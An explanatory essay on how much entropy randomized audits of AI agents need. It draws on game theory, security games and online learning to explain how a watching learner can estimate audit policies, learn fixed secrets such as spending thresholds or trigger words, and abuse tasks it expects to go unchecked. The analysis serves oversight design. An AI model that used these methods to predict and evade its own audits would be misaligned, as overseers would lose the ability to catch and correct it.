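# How much entropy randomized oversight needs to resist a patient learner

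## What randomized oversight is and how its unpredictability is measured

Randomized oversight means choosing at random which acts to check, when to check them, or which test to apply. The overseer chooses and carries out the checks. The party being checked is called the learner because it sees past checks and can try to predict later ones. Overseers randomize because they lack the resources to check everything. If an overseer can check only a tenth of what the learner does, and the learner knows which tenth, it can do as it likes in the other nine tenths.

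*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a design for supervising long-lived personal AI agents in which an audit scheduler receives a fixed budget per cycle. Each kind of audit uses part of the budget and has an estimated strength, and the scheduler picks the combination that fits the budget and has the best overall chance of catching a fault. It then randomizes which of the agent's claims are audited, on the grounds that an agent that games predictable audits is in effect not audited at all. The strength estimates are useful only while the agent cannot predict which claims will be audited.

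### Matching pennies and the rate of checking

The simplest model of randomized oversight is the game of matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal the coins together. One player wins a unit if the coins match, and the other wins a unit if they differ. The overseer is the player who wants a mismatch, and chooses heads to check a task or tails to leave it unchecked. The learner chooses the side it expects the overseer to choose. It wins if it guesses right, because it can abuse a task that will go unchecked and behave well on one that will be checked.

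A learner can beat any fixed pattern once it has spotted it. In matching pennies, if the overseer plays heads with probability p, a learner that knows p bets on the likelier side and gains |2p − 1| per round on average, which falls to zero only at p = 1/2. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) notes that the game has a single Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own). At this equilibrium, both players flip a fair coin every round, so each uses n random bits over n rounds.

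The stakes are less even in real oversight, where a check costs money and a penalty usually hurts the learner more than one undetected abuse helps it. Suppose the learner gains g from an undetected abuse and loses L from a detected one. If the chance of a check is p, and a check always detects abuse, then abusing a task brings the learner (1 − p)g − pL on average. This is zero at p = g/(g + L), which is 0.1 when the penalty is nine times the gain.

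So a heavier penalty permits a lower rate of checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models AI oversight as a game between a solver and an auditor and derives the same relation. It connects this relation to economists' "paradox of penalties", in which a larger penalty makes the auditor check less often, while the frequency of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. In the laboratory experiments that the paper cites, heavier punishment reduced inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

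As a running example, suppose an overseer faces 10,000 tasks and checks each one independently with probability 0.1, which makes about 1,000 checks. The learner gains g by abusing an unchecked task and incurs a penalty of 9g for abusing a checked one. A learner that cannot tell the tasks apart gains nothing, on average, by abusing any of them. If it can identify a group of tasks whose chance of a check is only 0.05, abusing each of those brings an average of 0.95g − 0.05 × 9g = 0.5g. A learner that knew in advance which tasks would be checked would abuse the other 9,000 or so and gain about 9,000g with no penalty. The overall rate of checking is 0.1 in all three cases.

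### Policy, fixed secret and draw

"Learning the pattern" can mean learning the overseer's policy, its draws or its fixed secrets, and these call for different defences. A configuration is one concrete choice of what to check, when and by which test. The policy is the probability distribution from which the overseer picks configurations, and a draw is the configuration picked on a given occasion, such as a check on task 4,172. A fixed secret is a hidden choice that the overseer makes once and reuses over many checks, such as the design of a hidden test or the seed from which a computer generates many later choices.

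The running example contains no fixed secret, but an overseer could introduce one to save effort, by picking a digit from 0 to 9 at random and checking every task whose number ends in that digit. A newcomer who knows only this policy still gives each task a 0.1 chance of a check, and the overseer still makes 1,000 checks, but a single digit now determines all of them.

Cryptographers have long held that such a system should remain secure even when the adversary knows everything about it except the key. This is the modern form of a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The reasoning is largely practical, since a key is smaller and easier to replace than a design that many people and machines share.

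In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption about ciphers. He supposed that the enemy knows every transformation the system might apply and the probability of every key, but not which key is in use. Shannon defended the assumption as pessimistic and therefore safe, even if real adversaries often know much less, and as realistic in the long run, because someone will eventually find the system out. He added that uncertainty about which type of system is in use can count as part of the key. He also pointed out the parallel with game theory, where the analyst supposes that the opponent "finds out" the strategy of play.

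For an overseer, this principle means designing the policy on the assumption that the learner knows it, though the overseer need not publish it. An overseer that checks each task independently with probability 0.1 could announce that rule and lose nothing, whereas one that secretly never checks work submitted at weekends depends on the learner not finding out. A minimax policy satisfies the principle by construction, because it gives the overseer the best guaranteed result against a learner who knows the policy.

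A fixed secret corresponds to the key. It can be kept hidden, but all the protection then depends on it, so it has to be hard to guess and easy to replace. The secret digit is easy to replace but also easy to guess, since it has only ten possible values, and the first check that the learner sees reveals it. By Shannon's first reply, an unpublished policy is also a fixed secret if the overseer relies on the learner not knowing it. The weekend rule is an example when it is used this way, and each quiet weekend reveals a little more of it.

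The draw needs to stay secret only until the learner has acted. If the draws are independent, the overseer can publish yesterday's list of checks without revealing anything about today's.

### Shannon entropy and min-entropy

How hard a secret or a draw is to guess can be put in bits. NIST's *Entropy*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes entropy as the uncertainty an attacker faces in determining a secret's value, and equates n bits of it with the uncertainty of a uniformly random n-bit string. For distributions that are not uniform there is more than one way to do the sum. Shannon entropy averages over all outcomes:

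H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

It is the average number of bits needed to specify the outcome. Min-entropy looks only at the likeliest outcome:

H∞(X) = −log₂(max p(x))

NIST's *min-entropy* entry describes this second quantity as a worst-case measure of unpredictability. If N outcomes are equally likely, both formulas give log₂ N.

The choice between Shannon entropy and min-entropy matters a great deal when the distribution is skewed. An overseer might have a library of 2²⁰ + 1 hidden tests, a little over a million. Half the time it uses a default test, and otherwise it picks evenly among the remaining 2²⁰, so each of those has probability 2⁻²¹. The Shannon entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 21 = 11 bits, but the min-entropy is only 1 bit, because a learner that prepares for the default test is right half the time.

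The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith shows in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that the gap has no upper limit, because Shannon entropy can be arbitrarily high even when a single value has probability close to 1. Shannon entropy can also mislead about how much of a secret remains hidden after a leak. For example, one program might reveal all of a random 80-bit secret when its last three bits are zero, and otherwise reveal only that they are not all zero. By the Shannon measure, about 69.8 bits stay hidden on average. A second program that always reveals the last 11 bits leaves 69 hidden, so it looks slightly worse. Yet the first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while after the second an adversary's best guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁹. Min-entropy avoids this mistake and also limits the success of repeated guessing, because m guesses succeed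 with at most m times the probability of the best single guess. A learner with 1,000 guesses therefore has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a secret with 20 bits of min-entropy.

In the running example, a single decision has two outcomes, "check" with probability 0.1 and "no check" with probability 0.9. Its Shannon entropy is

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

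The entropies of independent choices add up, so the whole run carries 10,000 × 0.469 = 4,690 bits. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, measure a strategy for repeated play similarly. They add up the entropy of the player's choices at each stage, along the history of play that gives the largest total. Here every history gives the same total.

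The min-entropy of one decision is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits, or 1,520 bits for the run, whose likeliest list of checks is the empty one, with probability 0.9 to the power 10,000. A learner that always guesses "no check" is right nine times in ten, but the penalty already allows for that. The overseer's trouble starts when the learner can move its estimate of the chance of a check on a particular task away from 0.1. A policy that checks a tenth of tasks should therefore be compared with 0.469 bits of Shannon entropy per decision, the most that this rate permits, rather than the full bit of a fair coin.

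Neither measure depends on how many configurations exist. Each of the 10,000 tasks is either checked or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of checks whatever the policy. Three policies compare as follows.

| Policy for 10,000 tasks | Size of the configuration space, in bits | Shannon entropy | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin for each task | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Each task with probability 0.1 | 10,000 | 4,690 | 1,520 |
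| One secret last digit | 10,000 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

The last-digit policy gives positive probability to only ten of those lists, and log₂ 10 is 3.32.

Passwords are the best-measured example of choices that have little entropy despite a huge space of possibilities. Eight lowercase letters allow about 209 billion strings, or 37.6 bits. In *The science of guessing*, Joseph Bonneau analysed the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users. He estimated that they gave fewer than 10 bits of security against an online attacker who tries a few popular guesses on many accounts, and about 20 bits against an optimal offline dictionary attack. Registering a payment card made no more difference to password strength than age or nationality did. Bonneau also found that Shannon entropy was impossible to estimate from any realistic sample, because rare values contribute so much of it, while the measures that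 matter most for guessing were the easiest to estimate. This helps an overseer test its own records for bias, because overused configurations show up first.

Language models have similar habits when asked for a random choice. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) asked a range of models for random numbers in small ranges and found the answers biased and close to deterministic, with large models no better than small ones. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked for a uniform integer from −10 to 10, which should carry log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits, but most models favoured ±3 and ±7. The same models mostly came close to uniform on four-digit PINs, and several were nearly uniform in one language and badly skewed in another, so a good result on one prompt is weak evidence about the next. A language model acting as an overseer would do better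 to use a random number generator than to make random choices itself.

### Two senses of patience

A patient learner watches for a long time before it acts. The relevant quantity is its observation budget, the number of checks or answers to probes that it sees first. Watching can reveal a fixed secret, as it does with the ciphers Shannon studied. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, has 26! possible keys. An enemy who intercepts 15 letters of English in this cipher usually still faces many plausible solutions, but after 50 letters there is usually only one. Intercepting more never increases the enemy's average uncertainty about the key.

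Game theory usually uses "patient" in a different sense, for a player who discounts later payoffs only a little. Budinich and Fortnow study a version of matching pennies with endless rounds and discounted payoffs. If each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, a win 100 rounds away is worth about 0.37 of a win now. If the factor is 0.9, it is worth less than 0.00003 of a win now, so hardly any learner would give up an immediate gain to prepare for it.

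Patience and a large observation budget often go together, since a player that cares about distant payoffs has a reason to behave well and watch for a while. But even an impatient learner has a large observation budget if it receives a complete log of past checks. Watching helps the learner only if the checks follow a pattern. If task numbers run in order, a learner facing the last-digit policy sees its first check within ten tasks and then knows which 8,991 of the remaining 9,990 are safe to abuse. If the checks are drawn independently, the chance of a check on the last task is still 0.1 after the learner has watched the other 9,999.

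## How many different checks a single decision needs

Independent draws leave the learner nothing to learn, but each draw uses random bits, and policies with more configurations need more bits per draw. An overseer with millions of possible checks needs to randomize over far fewer of them for a single decision. The number it needs depends on how many strategies the learner has, not on how many checks are possible.

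### The minimax policy

Suppose the overseer draws one configuration and the learner picks one strategy without seeing the draw. A table has a row for each configuration and a column for each strategy. The cell M(i, j) holds the overseer's loss when the overseer draws configuration i and the learner picks strategy j, on a scale from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst undetected abuse. The game is zero-sum if the learner gains exactly what the overseer loses.

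If the overseer draws configuration i with probability p(i), strategy j costs it Σ p(i)M(i, j) on average. A learner that knows the policy picks the strategy with the highest average, so the best result the overseer can guarantee is

V = min over p of max over j of Σ p(i)M(i, j).

A policy that reaches this minimum is a minimax policy, and V is the value of the game. Suppose an overseer can check only one of two tasks, and undetected abuse causes a loss of 1 on task A and 0.5 on task B. If the overseer checks each task half the time, the learner abuses A and the overseer loses 0.5 on average. Under the minimax policy, which is not uniform, the overseer checks A two thirds of the time and loses 1/3 on average whichever task the learner abuses.

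John von Neumann's min-max theorem shows that V would be the same if the learner had to announce its own mixed strategy first. So in a zero-sum game, the overseer loses nothing by following Kerckhoffs's principle against a learner that plays well.

### A short list is enough

A minimax policy may spread its probability over very many configurations. Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a short list does almost as well. If the learner has N strategies and losses lie between 0 and 1, there is a list of about ln N / (2ε²) configurations, possibly with repeats, from which an overseer can draw uniformly and lose at most V + ε on average, whatever the learner does.

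The proof builds the list by drawing s configurations independently from the minimax policy. Against one fixed learner strategy, the loss averaged over the list is a mean of s independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its expected value is at most V. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that such a mean strays far from its expected value, the average loss reaches V + ε with probability at most e^(−2sε²). With N strategies, the expected number that reach V + ε is therefore at most N × e^(−2sε²), which is below 1 once s exceeds ln N / (2ε²). Since the number of such strategies is always a whole number, an expected value below 1 means there is at least one list against which no strategy reaches V + ε.

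The 2 in the denominator comes from Hoeffding's inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. If losses ranged from −1 to 1, the same absolute ε would need a list four times as long.

Suppose the learner makes 40 yes-or-no choices, which gives it 2⁴⁰ strategies, or about 1.1 trillion. Then ln N = 40 × 0.693 = 27.7. For ε = 0.05, the list needs ln N / (2ε²) = 27.7 / 0.005, or about 5,550 configurations. Drawing one uniformly takes log₂ 5,550 = 12.4 bits. Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007), in *Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness*, treat short lists of this kind as the natural answer for a player who is short of randomness.

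| Learner's strategies | ε | Configurations in the list | Bits per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ | 0.05 | 5,546 | 12.4 |
| 2⁸⁰ | 0.05 | 11,091 | 13.4 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 0.025 | 22,181 | 14.4 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 0.01 | 138,630 | 17.1 |

Squaring the number of strategies, N, doubles ln N, which doubles the length of the list and adds one bit of entropy. Halving ε makes the list four times as long and adds two bits. An overseer that is unsure how resourceful the learner is can therefore guess high without needing many more bits.

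The proof shows only that a good list exists, but an overseer that knows its minimax policy can generate one with little extra work. If it samples 8,318 configurations from that policy instead of 5,546, the chance that the list fails against any of the 2⁴⁰ strategies is below one in a million. The guarantee covers every strategy at once, so the learner may know the list, and only the configuration drawn from it for the decision has to stay secret.

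The same arithmetic applies to a learner limited by the size of its program. There are at most 2ᵇ programs of b bits, so the list grows in proportion to b, and the bits per draw grow only with the logarithm of b. For a program of a million bits and ε = 0.05, the list has about 139 million configurations, but a draw from it takes 27 bits. At that scale, building the list is the hard part. Lipton and Young used this reasoning to prove that every yes-or-no problem has hard fixed tests. For circuits of size s, well below the size needed to solve the problem exactly, there is a collection of about 9s inputs on which every such circuit gets at least a sixth of the answers wrong.

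They also considered a player who can use several configurations at once. Suppose each configuration either catches a strategy or misses it, and the minimax policy catches every strategy at least half the time. Then there is a fixed set of 41 configurations that together catch all 2⁴⁰ strategies. An overseer able to run all 41 on every decision would need no randomness, so the 12.4 bits apply to an overseer that can run only one configuration per decision.

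### Whether the list could be shorter

Particular games often need fewer configurations than the formula gives. Kalyanaraman and Umans show that a player never needs more configurations than the opponent has strategies, so two are enough in matching pennies. In the running example, if the learner must choose which of the 10,000 tasks to abuse before it sees any check, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The last-digit policy is still optimal with ten configurations, because every plan of abuse gains the learner zero on average. So short a list becomes dangerous when the learner can see some checks before it acts on the remaining tasks.

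In general, though, the logarithm is necessary. Ingo Althöfer (1994), in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations*, found the sampling theorem independently and gave a game that shows why. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, describe the game in a few lines. Applied to oversight, the overseer has 40 tests and uses one, and the learner has time to prepare for any 20. The learner gets away with abuse if the overseer draws a test the learner has prepared for. Drawing uniformly from all 40 limits the learner to a success rate of one half. If the overseer draws from only 20 of its tests, the learner prepares for exactly those and succeeds every time.

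If the learner has one strategy for each way to choose 20 tests from 40, it has about 138 billion strategies, or roughly 2³⁷, and the overseer needs more than 20 tests to avoid certain defeat. In general, with 2b tests, the number of strategies N is less than 4ᵇ, so the overseer needs more than b tests, and b is more than half of log₂ N.

Althöfer's game leaves open whether the list must also grow as 1/ε². Klein and Young, in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, showed that it must by studying games whose payoffs are random zeros and ones. If the overseer keeps only a few columns of the payoff table, some of the opponent's many rows will by chance do unusually well against those columns combined. For a wide range of ε, the overseer therefore needs on the order of log N / ε² columns, which matches the upper bound up to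 a constant factor. Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026), in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, still cite these as the upper and lower bounds for approximate minimax strategies.

### What a longer list cannot repair

The theorem compares the list with V, and V may be bad. Suppose every configuration checks what the learner writes to a log and none checks what it sends over the network. A learner that leaks data over the network then succeeds against all of them, so V is 1. A single configuration already achieves this value, and adding another 5,549 from the same library doesn't improve it. Adding one configuration that monitors the network could lower V more than any amount of extra randomness would. The number of configurations or random bits is therefore not evidence that the checks are good.

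ε is a fraction of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. In the running example with exactly 1,000 checks, the learner's total ranges from −9,000g, if it abuses exactly the checked tasks, to +9,000g, if it abuses all the others. An ε of 0.05 therefore permits an average gain of 900g, a tenth of what a learner with perfect foresight would gain. An overseer may well find that too much.

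An additive margin is least useful when the overseer wants abuse to be very rare. Suppose the learner succeeds only if it guesses which of a million hidden tests is in use. The minimax policy limits its chance of success to one in a million. A list of 20 tests raises that chance to one in 20, which is within 0.05 of the optimum but 50,000 times as high. To stay within a factor of two of the optimum, the overseer needs half a million tests, or about 19 bits of entropy.

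Klein and Young's general rule for this relative standard is that coming within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum takes on the order of log N / (Vε²) configurations, so the list gets longer as V shrinks. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) proves that in some games the list grows in proportion to the number of strategies. The 12.4 bits are therefore a fair guide when the overseer can tolerate a small average loss, but min-entropy against the learner's best guess is the better measure when a single miss would be catastrophic.

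### What the learner gains by estimating the policy

So far the learner has known the policy from the start. A real learner usually has to estimate it from past checks, a problem researchers have studied most closely in security games. In these games, a defender spreads limited resources, such as patrols, over a set of targets. The defender keeps to one randomized policy while an attacker watches, estimates the policy and picks a target. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software built on such models.

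The defender commits only to the policy. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) assumes that an attacker can't see the day's draw and exploit it at once, because an attack takes too long to prepare. In the paper's airport example, an attacker notes where the checkpoints are on 20 days and strikes a week after finishing the plan.

If the overseer plays a minimax policy in a zero-sum game, the learner can't earn more than V, the value of the game, however long it watches. With a perfect estimate of the policy it earns V, and with a mistaken one it earns V or less.

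But an overseer might hope to do better than V by exploiting the learner's mistakes. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, asked how much it could gain this way. They compared a defender who designs for a fully informed attacker with one who knows that the attacker has exactly k observations and designs the best policy for that case. In both cases the attacker really has k observations, each showing one complete draw, and believes that the policy is whatever mixture it has seen. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the tailored policy's advantage in a zero-sum game is at most of order

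√(ln(mdk) / k).

Here m is the number of resources and d is the most targets one resource can cover at once, so a single draw can cover at most md targets. An overseer that makes 1,000 checks of one task each has m = 1,000 and d = 1.

The number of draws needed does not depend on the total number of targets, because k draws can cover at most mdk different targets. The attacker therefore sees at least one of the mdk + 1 most valuable targets go uncovered in all k draws, and it will prefer that target to any less valuable one. Only the estimates for these mdk + 1 targets can affect its choice, and by Hoeffding's inequality they are all close to the truth once k is large.

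The proof shows that the advantage is at most 2√(ln(mdk + 1)/k) + 2/(mdk + 1). For md = 1,000, this bound is 0.68 after 100 observations, 0.08 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million. No policy can gain more than 2 over another, so the bound is reassuring once a learner has seen thousands of draws but rules out very little after only a handful. In the airport example, with 20 observations, it is 1.4.

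Computing an exact minimax policy can be intractable in large security games, but a policy that falls short of the minimax guarantee by α adds only α to the bound.

### Misleading a learner that trusts what it has seen

Blum and colleagues also proved that tailoring can help the defender. For any m, d and k, they built a zero-sum game in which the tailored policy gains on the order of 1/√k. Half the targets are valuable and half nearly worthless, and one draw can cover either half. The minimax policy covers each half equally often, while the tailored policy covers the valuable half slightly more, by about one standard deviation of the attacker's estimate. Roughly 16% of the time, the attacker wrongly infers from its sample that the valuable targets are covered less often, so it attacks them and does worse than break even. With 100 observations, the defender gains about 0.016.

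A second construction gives a far larger gain, close to one half, when a draw can cover a huge number of targets. It uses 2k configurations to mislead an attacker who has seen k draws. For k = 2, there are four configurations, numbered 1 to 4, and six targets, each named after a pair of configurations (12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34). Each configuration covers the three targets whose names contain its number, so a uniform draw covers every target half the time. Suppose the attacker sees configurations 1 and 2. Together these cover every target except 34, so the attacker concludes that 34 is unguarded and attacks it. But configurations 3 and 4 both cover 34, so the attack fails half the time. Any two draws leave at least one target that looks unguarded in this way.

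Suppose there are 300 equally valuable targets and each draw covers three. The minimax policy covers each target with probability 0.01, so it stops 1% of attacks. The deceptive policy stops half of attacks, although it never covers 294 of the targets.

The payoff table here is the same as in Althöfer's game, where the learner has a strategy that defeats any given half of the configurations, so the overseer must use more than half. For the same reason, an attacker who has seen no more than half of the configurations always finds a strategy that would have defeated every one it saw, and wrongly concludes that the strategy is safe.

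The deception is fragile. The 294 targets outside the scheme look as unguarded to the attacker as target 34, and it attacks 34 only because the model breaks ties in favour of lower-numbered targets. If it chose at random among the targets it had never seen covered, it would almost always pick one that really is unguarded. Making the six targets slightly more valuable than the rest would remove the tie, but the deception would still require an attacker that assumes the coverage it sampled is the true policy. An attacker that knows the policy strikes one of the 294 and always succeeds.

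An attacker that watches a little longer also learns to avoid the six targets the deceptive policy covers. It has seen all six covered once a third different configuration appears, which takes just over four draws on average. The defender loses little when this happens, because covering three of 300 targets protects almost nothing anyway. With only 12 targets, the minimax policy would stop a quarter of attacks, while the deceptive one would stop half or none, depending on whether the attacker knows which six targets it covers.

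The scheme also quickly becomes impractical. To mislead an attacker with ten observations, it needs 184,756 targets, and each draw must cover half of them. All of the protection beyond V now depends on a fixed secret, the policy itself.

### When the game is not zero-sum

Real overseers seldom lose exactly what the learner gains, and the upper bound fails outside zero-sum games. Blum and colleagues show this with two targets and one patrol. The attacker gets 1 for attacking either target when it is uncovered and 0 when the patrol is there. The defender gets 1 for stopping an attack on target 1 and 0 for failing to stop it. On target 2, the defender gets 0 for stopping an attack and −1 for failing. The defender would therefore much rather be attacked at target 1, while the attacker is indifferent between the targets.

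Against a fully informed attacker, the best policy covers each target half the time. The attacker is then indifferent, the model assumes it attacks target 1, and the defender averages 0.5. Under this policy, an attacker with an odd number of observations is never indifferent, because it has seen one target covered more often than the other. It attacks each target half the time, and the defender averages zero, however large the odd number is.

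The defender can fix this with little loss by covering target 1 slightly less than half the time. An attacker with enough observations then notices and attacks it, and the defender gets nearly 0.5 again. (The paper prints the tilt in the opposite direction, but the argument only works if target 1 is the less protected one.) The tilt has to exceed the attacker's sampling error. After 10,000 observations the standard error is 0.005, so covering target 1 with probability 0.48 is ample. The original design failed because it relied on an exact tie. An overseer can avoid this by adding a margin, without knowing the observation budget precisely.

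An and colleagues found much larger gains from designing for limited surveillance. In randomly generated games with payoffs between −100 and 100, they compared a policy designed for a fully informed attacker with one tailored to the attacker's true number of observations. The first policy scored 49.3 points lower than the tailored one when the attacker had one observation and 26.2 points lower when it had ten. Tailoring the policy had a similar advantage in games with payoffs from the airport's canine patrols.

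Blum and colleagues point out that these games were not zero-sum, so the two results do not conflict. Even in a zero-sum game, ten observations are too few for the bound to rule out gains of this size. Much of the gain came from the defender knowing that the attacker learned slowly and how it would misjudge the evidence. In the default setting, the attacker began with a belief equivalent to 55 earlier observations spread evenly over five targets. If it then saw the patrol at the same target all ten times, it still put the chance of finding the patrol there at only 21/65, or 32%.

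Even in zero-sum games, a defender can benefit from knowing an attacker's exact observation budget when that budget is small. In one example from the same paper, the defender can cover one of two targets, which are worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. Against an attacker with one observation, the defender's best average is −0.497, the same as its minimax guarantee. Against an attacker with two, it improves to −0.469, so the extra observation leaves the attacker worse off. This happens because the attacker now has a good chance of seeing each target covered once. It then attacks the more valuable target, so the defender can add protection there in advance. The authors warn that such a policy could backfire if the estimate of the budget is slightly wrong.

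In the reported results, underestimating the attacker's number of observations hurt the defender more than overestimating it. When the attacker had ten observations, a defender who assumed five lost 21.7 points relative to the tailored policy. One who assumed a single observation lost 41.0, much more than the 26.2 lost by designing for full information. Assuming ten observations when there were five cost only 8.2 points. An overseer that tailors its policy should therefore lean towards overestimating how many observations the learner has, and one with no good estimate is safer assuming that the learner has full information.

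*Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) models an attacker who decides when to stop observing and attack. Each observation subtracts a fixed amount from the attacker's payoff but shifts its belief less than the one before, so it always attacks after some maximum number of observations. With a deduction of 0.4 per observation and payoffs between −10 and 10, that maximum averaged 30. The defender did better by planning for this stopping rule than by assuming either a fixed number of observations or full knowledge. But halving the deduction roughly doubles the maximum, and as the deduction approaches zero, the defender's best policy approaches the one for a fully informed attacker.

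## How many observations reveal a fixed secret

The defenders in these security games kept one policy but drew a new configuration each day. Suppose an overseer instead draws once and keeps the result, as when one secret last digit decides which of the 10,000 tasks are checked. The result is then a fixed secret, and each task gives the learner some evidence about it.

### The halving algorithm

Suppose an overseer checks every payment above a secret limit, chosen from 16 candidates: $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $16,000. The learner knows the candidates. It predicts whether the overseer will check each payment, and then finds out.

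A careless learner could pick any limit that fits the evidence so far and predict from that one alone. A mistake might then rule out only the limit it picked, so it could make up to 15 mistakes. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, compare this method with a much better one, the halving algorithm. A learner using this algorithm keeps a list of every candidate that fits the evidence and predicts the outcome that most of them imply. After each result, it crosses off every candidate that was wrong. If the true limit is $11,000, five payments might go as follows.

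| Payment | Candidates predicting a check | Candidates predicting none | Learner's prediction | Result | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,500 | 12 | 4 | Check | Check | 12 |
| $6,500 | 6 | 6 | Check | No check (mistake) | 6 |
| $9,500 | 3 | 3 | Check | No check (mistake) | 3 |
| $10,500 | 1 | 2 | No check | No check | 2 |
| $11,500 | 1 | 1 | No check | Check (mistake) | 1 |

In a tie the learner may guess either way, and here it guesses wrong each time. It still makes only three mistakes.

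When a learner predicts by majority vote among the remaining candidates, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so after M mistakes at most K/2ᴹ of the original K remain. The true candidate is never wrong and so is never eliminated, which means K/2ᴹ is at least 1 and M is at most log₂ K. The limit is four mistakes for 16 candidates, 19 for a million, and 40 for 2⁴⁰.

*Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025), one of many papers that use the method, credits it to Barzdin (1972) and Littlestone (1988). It names the method's running time as the main downside, because the learner may have to go through a huge list of candidates. An overseer shouldn't rely on that slowness for protection. For example, an overseer might check every document that contains any of ten secret trigger words from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are about 2¹⁴⁴ possible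 sets of ten, too many to list. But Littlestone's Winnow algorithm learns rules of this form without listing them, and the number of mistakes it makes grows only in proportion to the number of trigger words times the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

The halving algorithm also needs one candidate to be right every time. The post *Binomial Weighting* points this out and describes a variant for cases where no candidate is. If the overseer adds a few random checks to those its secret rule requires, a single unexpected check no longer proves a candidate wrong. The learner then has to weigh candidates by probability instead of crossing them off.

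### When the raw count overstates the difficulty

A learner can learn some secrets with far fewer than log₂ K mistakes. Suppose an overseer secretly picks three of 1,000 accounts and checks everything they do. There are 166,167,000 ways to pick three, so the halving limit is 27 mistakes. But a learner can predict "no check" for every account it has never seen checked. It is wrong only the first time each of the three accounts acts, so it makes at most three mistakes.

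The Littlestone dimension gives the exact number. It is defined using an adversary who chooses the tasks and, after each prediction, announces the opposite result, but whose announced results must always fit at least one candidate. The adversary's plan is a tree in which each result leads to a next task. The Littlestone dimension is the depth d of the deepest complete tree in which every path of results fits some candidate.

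The adversary can therefore force d mistakes on any learner that predicts without randomizing. A learner can also limit its mistakes to d. At each task, it splits the candidates into those that would remain after a check and those that would remain after no check, and predicts the result whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. If a mistake failed to lower the dimension, both groups would have dimension d. Joining their two trees under the current task would make a tree of depth d + 1, which contradicts the definition of d.

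A complete tree of depth d has 2ᵈ paths, and each needs its own candidate, so d is at most log₂ K. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) also gives a lower limit, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of tasks on which the candidates allow every combination of check and no check. Any three accounts allow all eight combinations, so the dimension in that example is exactly three.

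*Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the secret is a d-dimensional subspace, a set of vectors built by combining d basic ones. The learner predicts "yes" only for vectors it can build from the positive cases it has seen. Each mistake gives it a new independent vector, so it makes at most d mistakes. With strings of 40 bits and d = 3, there are about 2¹¹³ possible subspaces, but the learner makes at most three mistakes.

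The spending limit is at the other extreme. Each payment can split the remaining limits in half, so the dimension is 4, which is log₂ 16, the maximum for 16 possible limits. Sutherland and Hu show that if the limit could be any real number, the adversary could always pick the midpoint of the remaining range and the mistakes would never end. This helps the overseer less than it might seem, because a learner that knows the limit to within $10 can keep its payments $10 below the range and never needs the exact figure.

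An ordinary stream of tasks is also less hostile to the learner than the one this adversary chooses. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) cites a result showing that a learner who knows the whole sequence of tasks in advance can reduce its mistakes to the order of √d, but no lower.

The number of mistakes a learner makes doesn't determine how many observations it has made, however. The learner facing three secret accounts could process a million tasks from the other 997 without making a mistake or finding any of the three. To know how long a secret lasts, an overseer needs to know how much each observation reveals.

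### Entropy divided by leakage

Leakage is the number of bits about the secret that one observation gives the learner. If the secret has H bits of entropy and each observation leaks λ bits, roughly H/λ observations reveal the secret. Shannon called the corresponding quantity for ciphers the unicity distance, the length of intercepted text at which only one key is likely to fit.

The substitution cipher shows where the formula comes from. It has 26! possible keys, or 88.4 bits. English has a redundancy of 3.4 bits per letter, according to lecture slides from the University of Virginia (2001), so a wrong key has a probability of about 2^(−3.4n) of turning n letters of ciphertext into plausible English. Multiplying this probability by 26! gives the expected number of wrong keys that still fit, which falls to about one when n = 88.4/3.4 = 26.

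The slides add that unicity distance is the amount of text that someone who can try every key needs to identify the right one, not the amount a practical attack needs. With less text, even that person can't tell whether a guess is right. The distance is infinite if the original message is a random string of bits, because such a message has no redundancy. It is also infinite for the one-time pad, a cipher that uses fresh key material for every letter, much as an overseer might make a fresh draw for every task.

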